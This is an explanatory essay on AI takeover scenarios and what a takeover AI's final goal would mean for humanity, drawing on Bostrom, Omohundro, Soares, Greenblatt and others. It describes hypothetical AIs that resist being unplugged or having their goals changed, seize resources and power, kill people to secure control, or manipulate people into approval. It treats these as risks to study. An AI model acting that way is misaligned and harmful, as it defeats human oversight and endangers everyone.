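# How an AI's final goal shapes what happens to humanity after a takeover

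## Final goals, instrumental goals and the possible fates of humanity

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power, against the intentions of their developers and outside the control of any human group. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) traces the worry to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Most later work is about how likely a takeover is and how to prevent one. Writers who take the danger equally seriously disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. Some expect everyone to die, while others expect a large part of humanity to live on under AI rule. Much depends on what the AI would be trying to achieve, and in particular on whether people matter to it at all.

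### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only as a step towards a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns, which people file to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they do care about. Hardly anyone values the completed form itself, so people would stop filing if the government abolished the tax.

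An AI drops an instrumental goal when it stops being useful, even if human survival depends on that goal. For example, an AI might protect people because it needed them to run power stations, but only until machines could run the stations better. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate more decimals of pi, and which behaves well because good behaviour currently gets it more decimals. Once it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, its conduct would change immediately, although its final goal had stayed the same.

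### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position along one axis doesn't determine its position along a perpendicular axis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. According to the thesis, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily have wise or kindly goals, and could use its skill to count the grains of sand on a beach.

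Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, not which goals developers are likely to produce, though Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human-like values.

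The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that this account of intelligence is too narrow. A superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds people in virtually every domain, would presumably be better at ethical reasoning too. It should therefore work out that killing everyone for a trivial goal is wrong, and give the goal up.

Häggström replies that an AI can know a moral claim without caring about it. An AI whose sole final goal is to win games of Go could understand that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. It would still have no reason to hold back, because neither fact affects how many games it wins. Reflecting on its goal would not help much either, because the AI would use that same goal to judge whether another was better.

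Häggström argues that ethics would restrain such a machine only if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent who knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out, and he admits that his own argument is partly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. If morality required maximising pleasure, an AI that obeyed it could have reason to replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

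### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. If this is right, an AI's behaviour would be partly predictable even if it could have almost any final goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), an early statement of the case, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

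Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players (*Rational agents have universal drives*, 2013). An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it believes that one engineer will keep trying, it has reason to kill the engineer, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. Extra computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would even resist an attempt to make it enjoy checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

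Bostrom put the point more generally. Some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five:

- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- improving one's own reasoning
- better technology
- more resources

He prefers not to call instrumental goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue such a goal without one, as people do when they file tax returns. These goals could endanger humans because people might threaten an AI's plans, and their bodies and surroundings are made of material it could use.

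The scope of the argument is disputed. Bostrom himself notes that an agent may have little reason to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, or if rivals already hold them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine two further objections in *Misalignment or misuse?* The first, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power may serve most goals no better than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks as well as benefits. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far superior to people, and that extreme power clearly helps with open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", which have no limit in space or time. The second objection is that a trained AI may have no single goal to maximise, only a collection of habits that different situations trigger. They reply that any system worth calling generally intelligent will be able to plan,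 and that habits which training selected for usefulness could include seizing power.

Both replies are strongest for very capable AIs with very ambitious goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems with closed-ended goals, or without a coherent goal, may be less inclined to take extreme measures. They call the argument credible but not established.

### Four attitudes to people

An AI's final goal can relate to people in four broad ways. A hostile AI values people's deaths or suffering as ends in themselves. An indifferent AI doesn't care whether people live or die. An AI that cares slightly would prefer that people survive, but would give up very little for it. An AI could also have a strong goal that concerns people, so that something about them is among its top priorities.

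A strong goal of this kind is not necessarily good for people. An AI whose main goal was human approval might rewire people's brains so that they approved of it. Ryan Greenblatt discusses this possibility in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. He thinks it is unlikely, and counts it as death if the change is drastic and the person did not agree to it. He thinks a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, might end up with some preference about people in particular, because people feature heavily in the training of present AI systems.

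An indifferent AI could harm people without having any quarrel with them, because people occupy and consume things it could use, and it would have no motive to leave them alone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares people to horses in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). The horse population fell steeply after the invention of the car, though nobody bore horses any ill will, and many of the horses that remain are there because some people like having them around. Soares also answers the common suggestion that an AI would ignore Earth because the rest of the universe holds so much more energy. He argues that a fully indifferent AI would take the energy in Earth's living things as well, as long as collecting it yielded more energy than it used.

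The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed much of this in a comment on Soares's post. He thinks a takeover could well leave most people alive, because sparing them would take such a tiny share of what an AI could eventually own that even a faint preference for or against their survival would outweigh any gain from their resources. He mainly disputes the assumption of total indifference, which he finds psychologically implausible in a mind that people created and dealt with. Greenblatt, who also expects many survivors, agrees with Soares about the pure case: if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die. That conclusion depends on the AI having a use for vast resources. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, suggests that an AI with narrow goals might leave people alone once it was too strong for them to threaten and no longer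 needed their labour.

### Three routes to mass death

People could die in large numbers for three different reasons, which Greenblatt separates.

**Killing for power.** Even an AI with no hostility to humans may kill them to make a takeover more likely to succeed or to keep power afterwards. The chess robot that removes the engineer is a small example. Greenblatt expects more deaths for this reason if the AIs are relatively weak, since survivors are a greater threat to a weak AI. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

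AIs in control of the economy might rapidly build mines, factories, power plants and computers, first on Earth and then in space. This expansion could kill people as a by-product if its waste heat boiled the oceans, if machines consumed the living world for energy and material, or if people were even slightly in the way.

**Killing for its own sake** happens when the AI's final goals include people's deaths, or some change to people that amounts to death. Greenblatt considers this the least important of the three, though not negligible.

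An AI's attitude to people affects each route differently. Slight care could be enough to prevent deaths from industrial expansion, because the AI would only have to accept a short delay or set aside a few resources. Slight care would do much less to stop an AI from killing for power, because the AI stands to lose everything if people defeat it. Even an AI that would rather people lived might then kill a great many of them. Once survivors can no longer threaten it, an AI that kills to win has no further reason to pursue them, unlike an AI that wants people dead, which has a reason to search for every survivor.

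The routes to human extinction can overlap. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is conflict among the AIs. An AI with no rivals gains little by growing a few days faster, but in a war that could decide who wins, so AIs at war might strip the planet of resources without regard for anyone living on it.

### The range of outcomes

The worst case by number of deaths is extinction. Greenblatt defines it more exactly than most, as the death of every human in the universe within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He does not count people as dead if they willingly let an AI scan their brains and run them as software, which is known as uploading.

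A takeover might kill nearly everyone without causing extinction. If an AI released a pandemic to break human resistance, scattered groups could survive, and their fate would depend on what the AI did next. People might also survive on an Earth where industry had wrecked the climate and much of the living world but left some of the planet habitable. If conditions outside became lethal, some could still live in a confined habitat. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared only slightly about people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or keep them only as uploads, which would take even fewer resources. Soares does not rule out a small future like this for humanity, perhaps on an asteroid that the AI had turned into a computer.

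Finally, people could live in comfort without power. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is subjection to someone else's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and worthwhile things to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. For example, an AI might bar them from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now, and otherwise leave their lives alone while it made every large decision itself. Survivors on a ruined Earth would probably be both incapacitated and disenfranchised. Greenblatt notes that some outcomes people survive could be as bad as death or worse.

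Takeover and extinction are therefore separate events. People can survive a takeover, which is a transfer of power, and extinction could happen without one, for instance if a failed takeover attempt set off a catastrophe that killed everyone. But a takeover could make extinction more likely. Many decisions today are made by people who want humanity to continue, and Bales observes that disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

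Specialists disagree about how often an AI takeover would lead to human extinction. Greenblatt guesses that it would about a quarter of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares regard everyone's death as overwhelmingly more likely than survival, and restate this view in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Public discussion often uses the word "doom" for both takeover and extinction. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported in September 2026, some people who give a probability of doom mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, so two people can give the same figure but expect different outcomes.

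## An AI that wants as much as possible of something unrelated to people

An AI could have a final goal that has no upper limit and doesn't involve people. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes how a well-meaning team of programmers could create one by making a mistake in designing its goals. The AI then turns the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

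### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom picked paperclips because the goal is arbitrary. Almost any other product would do, as long as the goal doesn't include people and can never be completed. To this AI, a world with eight billion people and a world with none are equally good if they contain the same number of paperclips. One more paperclip would always be better, so the AI always has a use for more metal, energy and space.

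The AI would probably need people at first, to mine its ore and repair its machines. Once machines could do this work better, the AI would no longer need people, and they would be using land and electricity that could go to factories.

In an often-quoted line from a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Even if the AI did not want human bodies in particular, people depend on soil, water, air and sunlight, and would die if the AI put those to other uses.

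### Why richer resources elsewhere would not protect Earth

A common objection is that an AI with the whole solar system available would not bother with Earth. In a 1999 mailing-list thread called *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Billy Brown doubted that a superintelligence would care about something as mundane as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if having people's atoms would make it even slightly better off, everyone could die.

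In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a resource is worth taking if it yields more energy than is used to collect it, so an indifferent AI can take both Earth and the asteroids. Suppose the rest of the solar system would supply a trillion units of energy, while stripping Earth would supply 1,000 units and use up 10. Earth's share of the total is only a billionth, but the AI still gains 990 units by taking it.

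In deciding whether to mine Earth, the AI would have to consider what else its machines could do in the same time. If machines were scarce, it might send them to the richest deposits first and leave Earth for later. That would only delay humanity's end, because the AI could build more machines. There might not even be a delay, because the AI would start out on Earth.

The AI could burn living things for energy. By Soares's rough recollection, burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as the land receives from a day's sunlight. He argues that the AI could use the extra energy to think, design and launch spacecraft sooner. Starting earlier would let it reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them permanently out of reach. Even without burning living things, the AI could kill everyone by enclosing the Sun to collect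 its light, leaving Earth to freeze. Soares adds that the AI might also want to kill people because survivors might build a rival AI.

He also considers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows. He answers that people can't yet turn the materials in a cow into something they would rather have, and that cows may become much rarer if people learn to grow good meat in laboratories. Similarly, an AI might keep people around only until it could make something more useful out of the materials in their bodies.

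Yudkowsky makes a similar argument with money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who would like it, because he would need some reason to. Yudkowsky's point is only that a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want, and he accepts that Arnault may give generously to causes he cares about.

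This argument is conditional on an AI giving people exactly zero weight and always being able to use more resources. Such an AI will kill people once it is able to. Soares acknowledges the condition, and told Christiano that his post was only about an AI that is utterly indifferent. He wrote that concluding people will probably die also requires a separate argument that AIs are unlikely to care about them at all. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth, but an AI with no concern for people would kill them even for that gain.

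### A mathematical version of the argument

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a simple mathematical model to make the assumptions explicit. It divides the universe into *n* regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step an agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among them. Some actions use up resources and others produce new ones. The agent's utility, a number that measures how well it has achieved its goal, is the sum of a separate score for the final state of each region:

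*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent always follows the plan that gives the highest total score, *U*. It is indifferent to a region if that region adds the same amount to *U* whatever happens there. Suppose people live in such a region, *h*. It adds the same amount to *U* whether it is thriving or lifeless, so the agent will act there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

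Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that returns everything invested in it and produces something extra. Solar panels, for example, take energy to build but later collect more than that. If *h* offers a cheap lunch and the agent has the spare resources to start it, carrying out the plan can't lower the agent's total.

The main, stronger result is that every optimal plan takes resources from *h* if a cheap lunch there would supply enough for the agent to score higher in the other regions than it could without any resources from *h*. This can hold even if the agent cares a little about *h*. If the state of *h* can change the agent's score by at most Δ, the agent will still take resources from *h* whenever they would raise its score elsewhere by more than Δ.

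These theorems show only that the agent takes something from *h*, which might not be enough to kill anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get closer to showing total destruction with an example they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values.

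Suppose people live in a region of three bits that the agent doesn't value, and the agent's factories are in another region of three bits, all 0s. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it can burn one factory bit and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns all three bits in the people's region instead, it can change the factory region to 111, for a score of 3. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere for the agent to improve, every optimal plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region the agent doesn't value.

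The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The agent maximises a single score, knows what its actions will lead to and finds the best plan.
- The regions are independent of one another, except that resources can move between them.
- Stripping a region produces more resources than it uses.
- The agent still has a use for the extra resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system could meet the first of these exactly, and that their model can't show when a more limited system would start to behave this way. The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes threats to its survival and rivals of similar strength awkward to represent. They defend the assumption about net resources by pointing out how much people already gain from exploiting Earth. They argue that a far more capable AI would probably profit from doing so too.

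In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calls the claim about indifferent agents plausible but not especially new. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. His main complaint is that the model takes the agent's values as given, so it provides no reason to expect an AI that puts a low value on people. Designers might give the human region a high value, and the agent would then move resources into it. This is a good objection to using the theorems as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the conditional claim about an AI with no concern for people.

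### Comparative advantage

An indifferent AI might still find it worthwhile to keep people alive and buy what they produce. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares trades only when trade would bring in more than force. People who expect trade to protect humanity often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that trade hotdogs and buns.

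| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

To get 30 hotdogs and 30 buns without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. With trade, Sylvania makes only hotdogs, producing 45 in 45 hours, and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs in 9 hours and 60 buns in 16 hours. Both countries end up with the same amount of food as before, but Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

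This works because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. Making one hotdog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. Both therefore gain if Freedonia gives Sylvania two buns for each hotdog, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

The example assumes that Freedonia will leave Sylvania alone if they don't trade. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains, the economist David Ricardo's original model compares trade with self-sufficiency, so Sylvania can always turn down a bad offer and go back to working 50 hours. It loses that protection if Freedonia can seize its land. Freedonia gains only one hour from the trade, so it would do better to take the land if that would save it two hours after subtracting the hours spent on conquest. Yudkowsky points to the European conquest of the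 Americas, where the land may have been worth at least as much to the conquerors as the labour of the people living on it.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. Sylvania's workers survive without trade because they have their own land and ovens. A worker who owns nothing has to live on wages, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the market wage for a large share of human labour could fall below subsistence.

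A wage depends on what the work is worth to the employer, while the cost of keeping a worker alive depends on the price of food, land and energy, so the wage can be lower than that cost. Suppose the land that feeds one person could instead power machines that do ten times as much work as that person. An AI that owned the land and cared only about output would use it for the machines. The AI could still find some task for the person, but the work would be worth less than the food the person needed.

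### What happened to horses

Machines have already done this to horses. Long after the Industrial Revolution began in England, horses still ploughed fields, pulled carriages and worked in mines, even though railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove machinery. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, reports that the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. The internal combustion engine then replaced them quickly, and by 1924 fewer than two million were left. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

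The feed was expensive because the land that grew it had other uses. A British farmer quoted by the transport magazine Access (2007) calculated that each horse ate the produce of five acres, enough land to feed six to eight people. Owners could free that land by switching to engines.

According to a reader's comment on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the US horse population fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, and has since recovered to about 6.65 million. This is no reason to expect a similar recovery for humans, since an indifferent AI would not keep people for pleasure as people keep horses.

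In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues that people would do better alongside AI than horses did alongside engines. Engines were better than horses at nearly everything horses did, and by a similar margin in each task. Tabarrok expects AI's lead over people to vary much more from task to task, which would leave people room to specialise. People can also become more productive by using new tools, while horses couldn't operate tractors. Finally, he expects people to own the AIs and spend much of the income on things that other people make. The last reason would no longer hold after a takeover, and people couldn't count on having access to the tools. Tabarrok describes a labour market in which people still have property rights, and his argument doesn't show that an AI with all the power would respect them.

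### Whether an indifferent AI would rule people instead

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson tries to show that an AI with all the power might spare people even if it gives no weight to their welfare. In the model, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. They are too weak to punish the AI and have nowhere to flee.

The AI can steal everything, which brings it a large amount *S* now but only a small amount *s* in each later period, because people lose their reason to produce. Or it can tax them, taking a moderate amount *T* every period and leaving enough for them to carry on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the AI places on zinc in the next period relative to zinc now. The AI will tax people if

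δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if stealing brings in 100 units now and 10 in each later period, and taxing brings in 40 in every period, the AI will tax if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough for this, because software has no natural lifespan. He thinks it would rule people as a self-interested autocrat and avoid destroying the source of its income.

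The conclusion depends on people's output being worth the resources they use. Thompson assumes that the AI couldn't produce more zinc by clearing people away and using its own machines. He defends this with comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at making zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering.

That would be a good reason to employ people if computing power were fixed, but an AI could build more computers and run more copies of itself. It would then be limited by energy, land and materials, which people also use. A patient AI would have more reason to replace people, since it could accept having less zinc for a while in return for having more from then on.

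Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have better options than people for almost every kind of work. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* (2025), they note that a person and an AI playing chess as a team now do worse than the AI alone. They argue that even if a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could get more variety for less energy by designing many different AIs.

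Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them as a side effect of its other activities. He suggests people could pay it to limit the damage. To pay it, they would need something the AI wanted and could not simply take.

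## Industrial growth that makes Earth unliveable

An AI that needs nothing from people, the last case Thompson considers, could still kill them through the side effects of its industry. Power stations and computers give off heat, solar collectors in space block sunlight, and machines take up land that could grow food. These effects are small or absent today, but they could be deadly if AI-run industry grew several thousandfold. An indifferent AI could do as much damage by expanding its industry as a hostile AI might do by altering the climate on purpose.

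### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Burning fuel or splitting atoms releases stored energy, which adds to the heat that Earth gets from the Sun. This warming is separate from the greenhouse effect, in which gases such as carbon dioxide slow the escape of heat, so an industry that emitted no carbon dioxide could still warm the planet. The extra warming is tiny so far. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

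Each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,360 watts of sunlight, and Earth reflects 29.3% of the sunlight that reaches it (Murphy, *Limits to economic growth*, 2022). Earth therefore absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. People use energy at a rate of about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, which is about 1/6,800 of that.

A warm object radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, counted in kelvins from absolute zero. Earth's temperature settles where it radiates as much energy as it takes in. Let *T*₀ be the present average of 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, and let *x* be waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. The new temperature *T* then satisfies

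*T*⁴ = *T*₀⁴ × (1 + *x*)

If waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight, Earth's absolute temperature rises by a factor of the fourth root of 1.01, or about 0.7 °C. If it reaches 100%, the temperature rises by a factor of the fourth root of 2, or about 55 °C.

Balbi and Lingam take three thresholds for dangerous warming from earlier research. Rapid warming of 6 °C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At 12 °C of warming, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 °C of warming, Earth could start to lose its water to space.

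| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Average warming | Doublings of present energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 6.1 |
| 9% | 6 °C | 9.2 |
| 18% | 12 °C | 10.2 |
| 72% | 42 °C | 12.3 |
| 100% | 55 °C | 12.7 |

The first six doublings would warm Earth by less than a degree, and fewer than seven more would raise the average temperature to about 70 °C. One more doubling would push it above the boiling point of water.

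How long this would take depends on the speed of growth. Murphy uses a rate of 2.3% a year, close to the historical trend. At that rate, energy use doubles every 30 years and waste heat matches sunlight in roughly 400 years. He presents this as proof that such growth has to stop, not as a forecast. Machines that built more machines might double their numbers much faster. If they doubled every year, the same growth would take about 13 years. Nobody has good evidence for a particular rate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that quickly but is weak evidence about factories.

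The formula gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle, but the oceans would delay the warming because they take a long time to heat up. Balbi and Lingam think their model probably understates the final temperature, because it leaves out atmospheric changes that would trap more heat.

The amount of warming also depends on where the energy comes from. Solar panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. For perfectly black panels, the added heat is about 30% of the power they collect. Covering the whole planet with them would warm it by about 27 °C, half as much as the last case in the table, but would leave no light for plants and supply only about 10,000 times present energy use. To grow further on Earth, an AI would have to use nuclear power or beam energy down from space, and all of that energy would become extra heat.

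An AI would have its own reasons to limit the heat, since computers work better when they are cool, and it could avoid the problem by moving its industry into space. But many machines can run at temperatures that would kill a person. An indifferent AI would stop heating Earth when the added heat hindered its goals more than the extra industry helped them, and people might be long dead by then.

### A swarm of collectors around the Sun

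Moving industry into space would avoid heating Earth but could deprive the planet of sunlight. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, two billion times what reaches Earth. An AI could capture most of this with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how quickly a human civilisation could build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, to show that launching probes to other galaxies is easier than it sounds. In the paper's design, automated machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into thin mirrors, which focus sunlight onto power stations. Half of Mercury's mass would make enough mirrors to cover a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit with a layer as heavy as half a millimetre of iron.

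They make five assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them.
- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material into space.
- Turning that material into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

New collectors supply the energy to launch more material, so the swarm grows exponentially. The first square kilometre of panels delivers about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power lifts 33 kilograms of material a second, or about five million tonnes in five years, which is enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. Six five-year rounds of growth at this rate would cover the sphere. In Armstrong and Sandberg's more careful calculation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

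The final stage is the least believable part of the schedule. Removing most of Mercury in four years would take hundreds of thousands of times more power than the planet receives from the Sun, and much of that power would turn into heat there. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core but don't solve it. A swarm might therefore take longer to build, or use material from asteroids, which shed heat more easily. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that such details hardly matter as long as each generation of collectors supplies enough energy to build a larger one.

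People on Earth would notice little until near the end. On this schedule, the swarm's area doubles about every six months. If the collectors were spread evenly, they would block 1% of Earth's sunlight about three and a half years before completion, and 50% only six months before.

A swarm of solar collectors that blocked Earth's sunlight would make harvests fail even if the planet stayed warm. The collectors would get hot and radiate infrared, and if most of the captured energy left the swarm this way, Earth would still receive a good deal of warmth, but plants can't grow on infrared.

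### The price of leaving Earth its sunlight

Earth's share of the Sun's output follows from simple geometry. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, and Earth blocks a disc of radius *R*. The share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

With *R* at 6,370 kilometres and *d* at 150 million kilometres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or just under half a billionth. Yudkowsky's comparison with $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune uses this figure.

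Leaving a gap of exactly this size would be difficult because it would have to follow Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days and Earth takes a year, so collectors would keep crossing the line between Earth and the Sun and would have to fold up or steer aside each time. A simpler design leaves a permanent ring-shaped gap in the sphere, facing every point on Earth's orbit. Seen from the Sun, this ring is as wide as Earth, about 0.005 degrees, and takes up a fraction *R*/*d* of the sphere, about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is over 90,000 times Earth's share at any one moment. In Arnault's case, the equivalent sum would rise from $77 to about $7 million.

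Both figures treat the Sun as a point of light, but it is a disc half a degree across in Earth's sky, and Earth gets full daylight only if the whole disc is visible. A permanent gap at Mercury's distance would therefore have to be about 170 times wider, taking up 0.7% of the sphere. The AI could recover nearly all of the lost energy by placing more collectors further out to catch the light that passed to either side of Earth.

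To preserve Earth's daylight, an AI would have to give up between half a billionth and nearly a hundredth of the Sun's output, depending on the design. An AI that cared slightly about people would have reason to look for designs that sacrifice less.

### Losing farmland without a takeover

A swarm on this scale suggests a single AI with a plan, but industry could also crowd people out if nobody had seized power and many AIs and companies were each pursuing their own business.

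*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans, based on who intended the killing: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. It illustrates each category with a story, and the stories are meant as possibilities, not predictions.

In the story where nobody intends this outcome, people come to treat humanoid robots as friends, and governments grant some robots legal rights. By 2030 robots work as legal persons, and they soon outdo people at almost every remaining job. They become the main producers and consumers, and later outnumber people as voters. In more and more regions, farming earns less than covering the same land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and pollution that is harmless to machines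 builds up. People protest, but they no longer have the money or votes to change anything. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

The machines in this story kill people who turn to violence, so not every death is an accident. Critch and Tsimerman class another of their stories as intentional, and it ends with AIs harvesting the living world, including people, for fuel and building materials. The boundary between accidental and intentional deaths is therefore blurred, but the starvation requires only a market in which people can't outbid machines for land.

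*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could end up in that position. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present largely because they need people to function. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy what they need because others need their work. If AIs did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them their influence over what the economy produces.

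"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of economic loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on state payments, while AIs make most of the decisions and use most of the resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. Entertainment and medical advice might be almost free while food is unaffordable.

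Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AIs working alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, the drift could begin while people still have jobs.

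Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Governments now need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue already tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a state with AI revenue and automated police would need its citizens even less.

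This is also why Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI obey its owner is not enough. Every AI could follow its instructions faithfully while the overall result moved further from what people wanted. They argue that this could end in human extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to live well and would have no way to keep it.

### Objections to the gradual story

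*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* on economic grounds. It accepts that wages would disappear but points out that some people would still own land, companies and computers, and would receive the income from AI labour. Even if AIs earned wages, competition among cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among people, with a few of them keeping control.

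That is a better argument against extinction than against mass death. People who owned nothing would survive only if the owners or the state chose to support them. Ownership would last only as long as courts and police enforced it, and in an automated state the courts and police would be AIs too.

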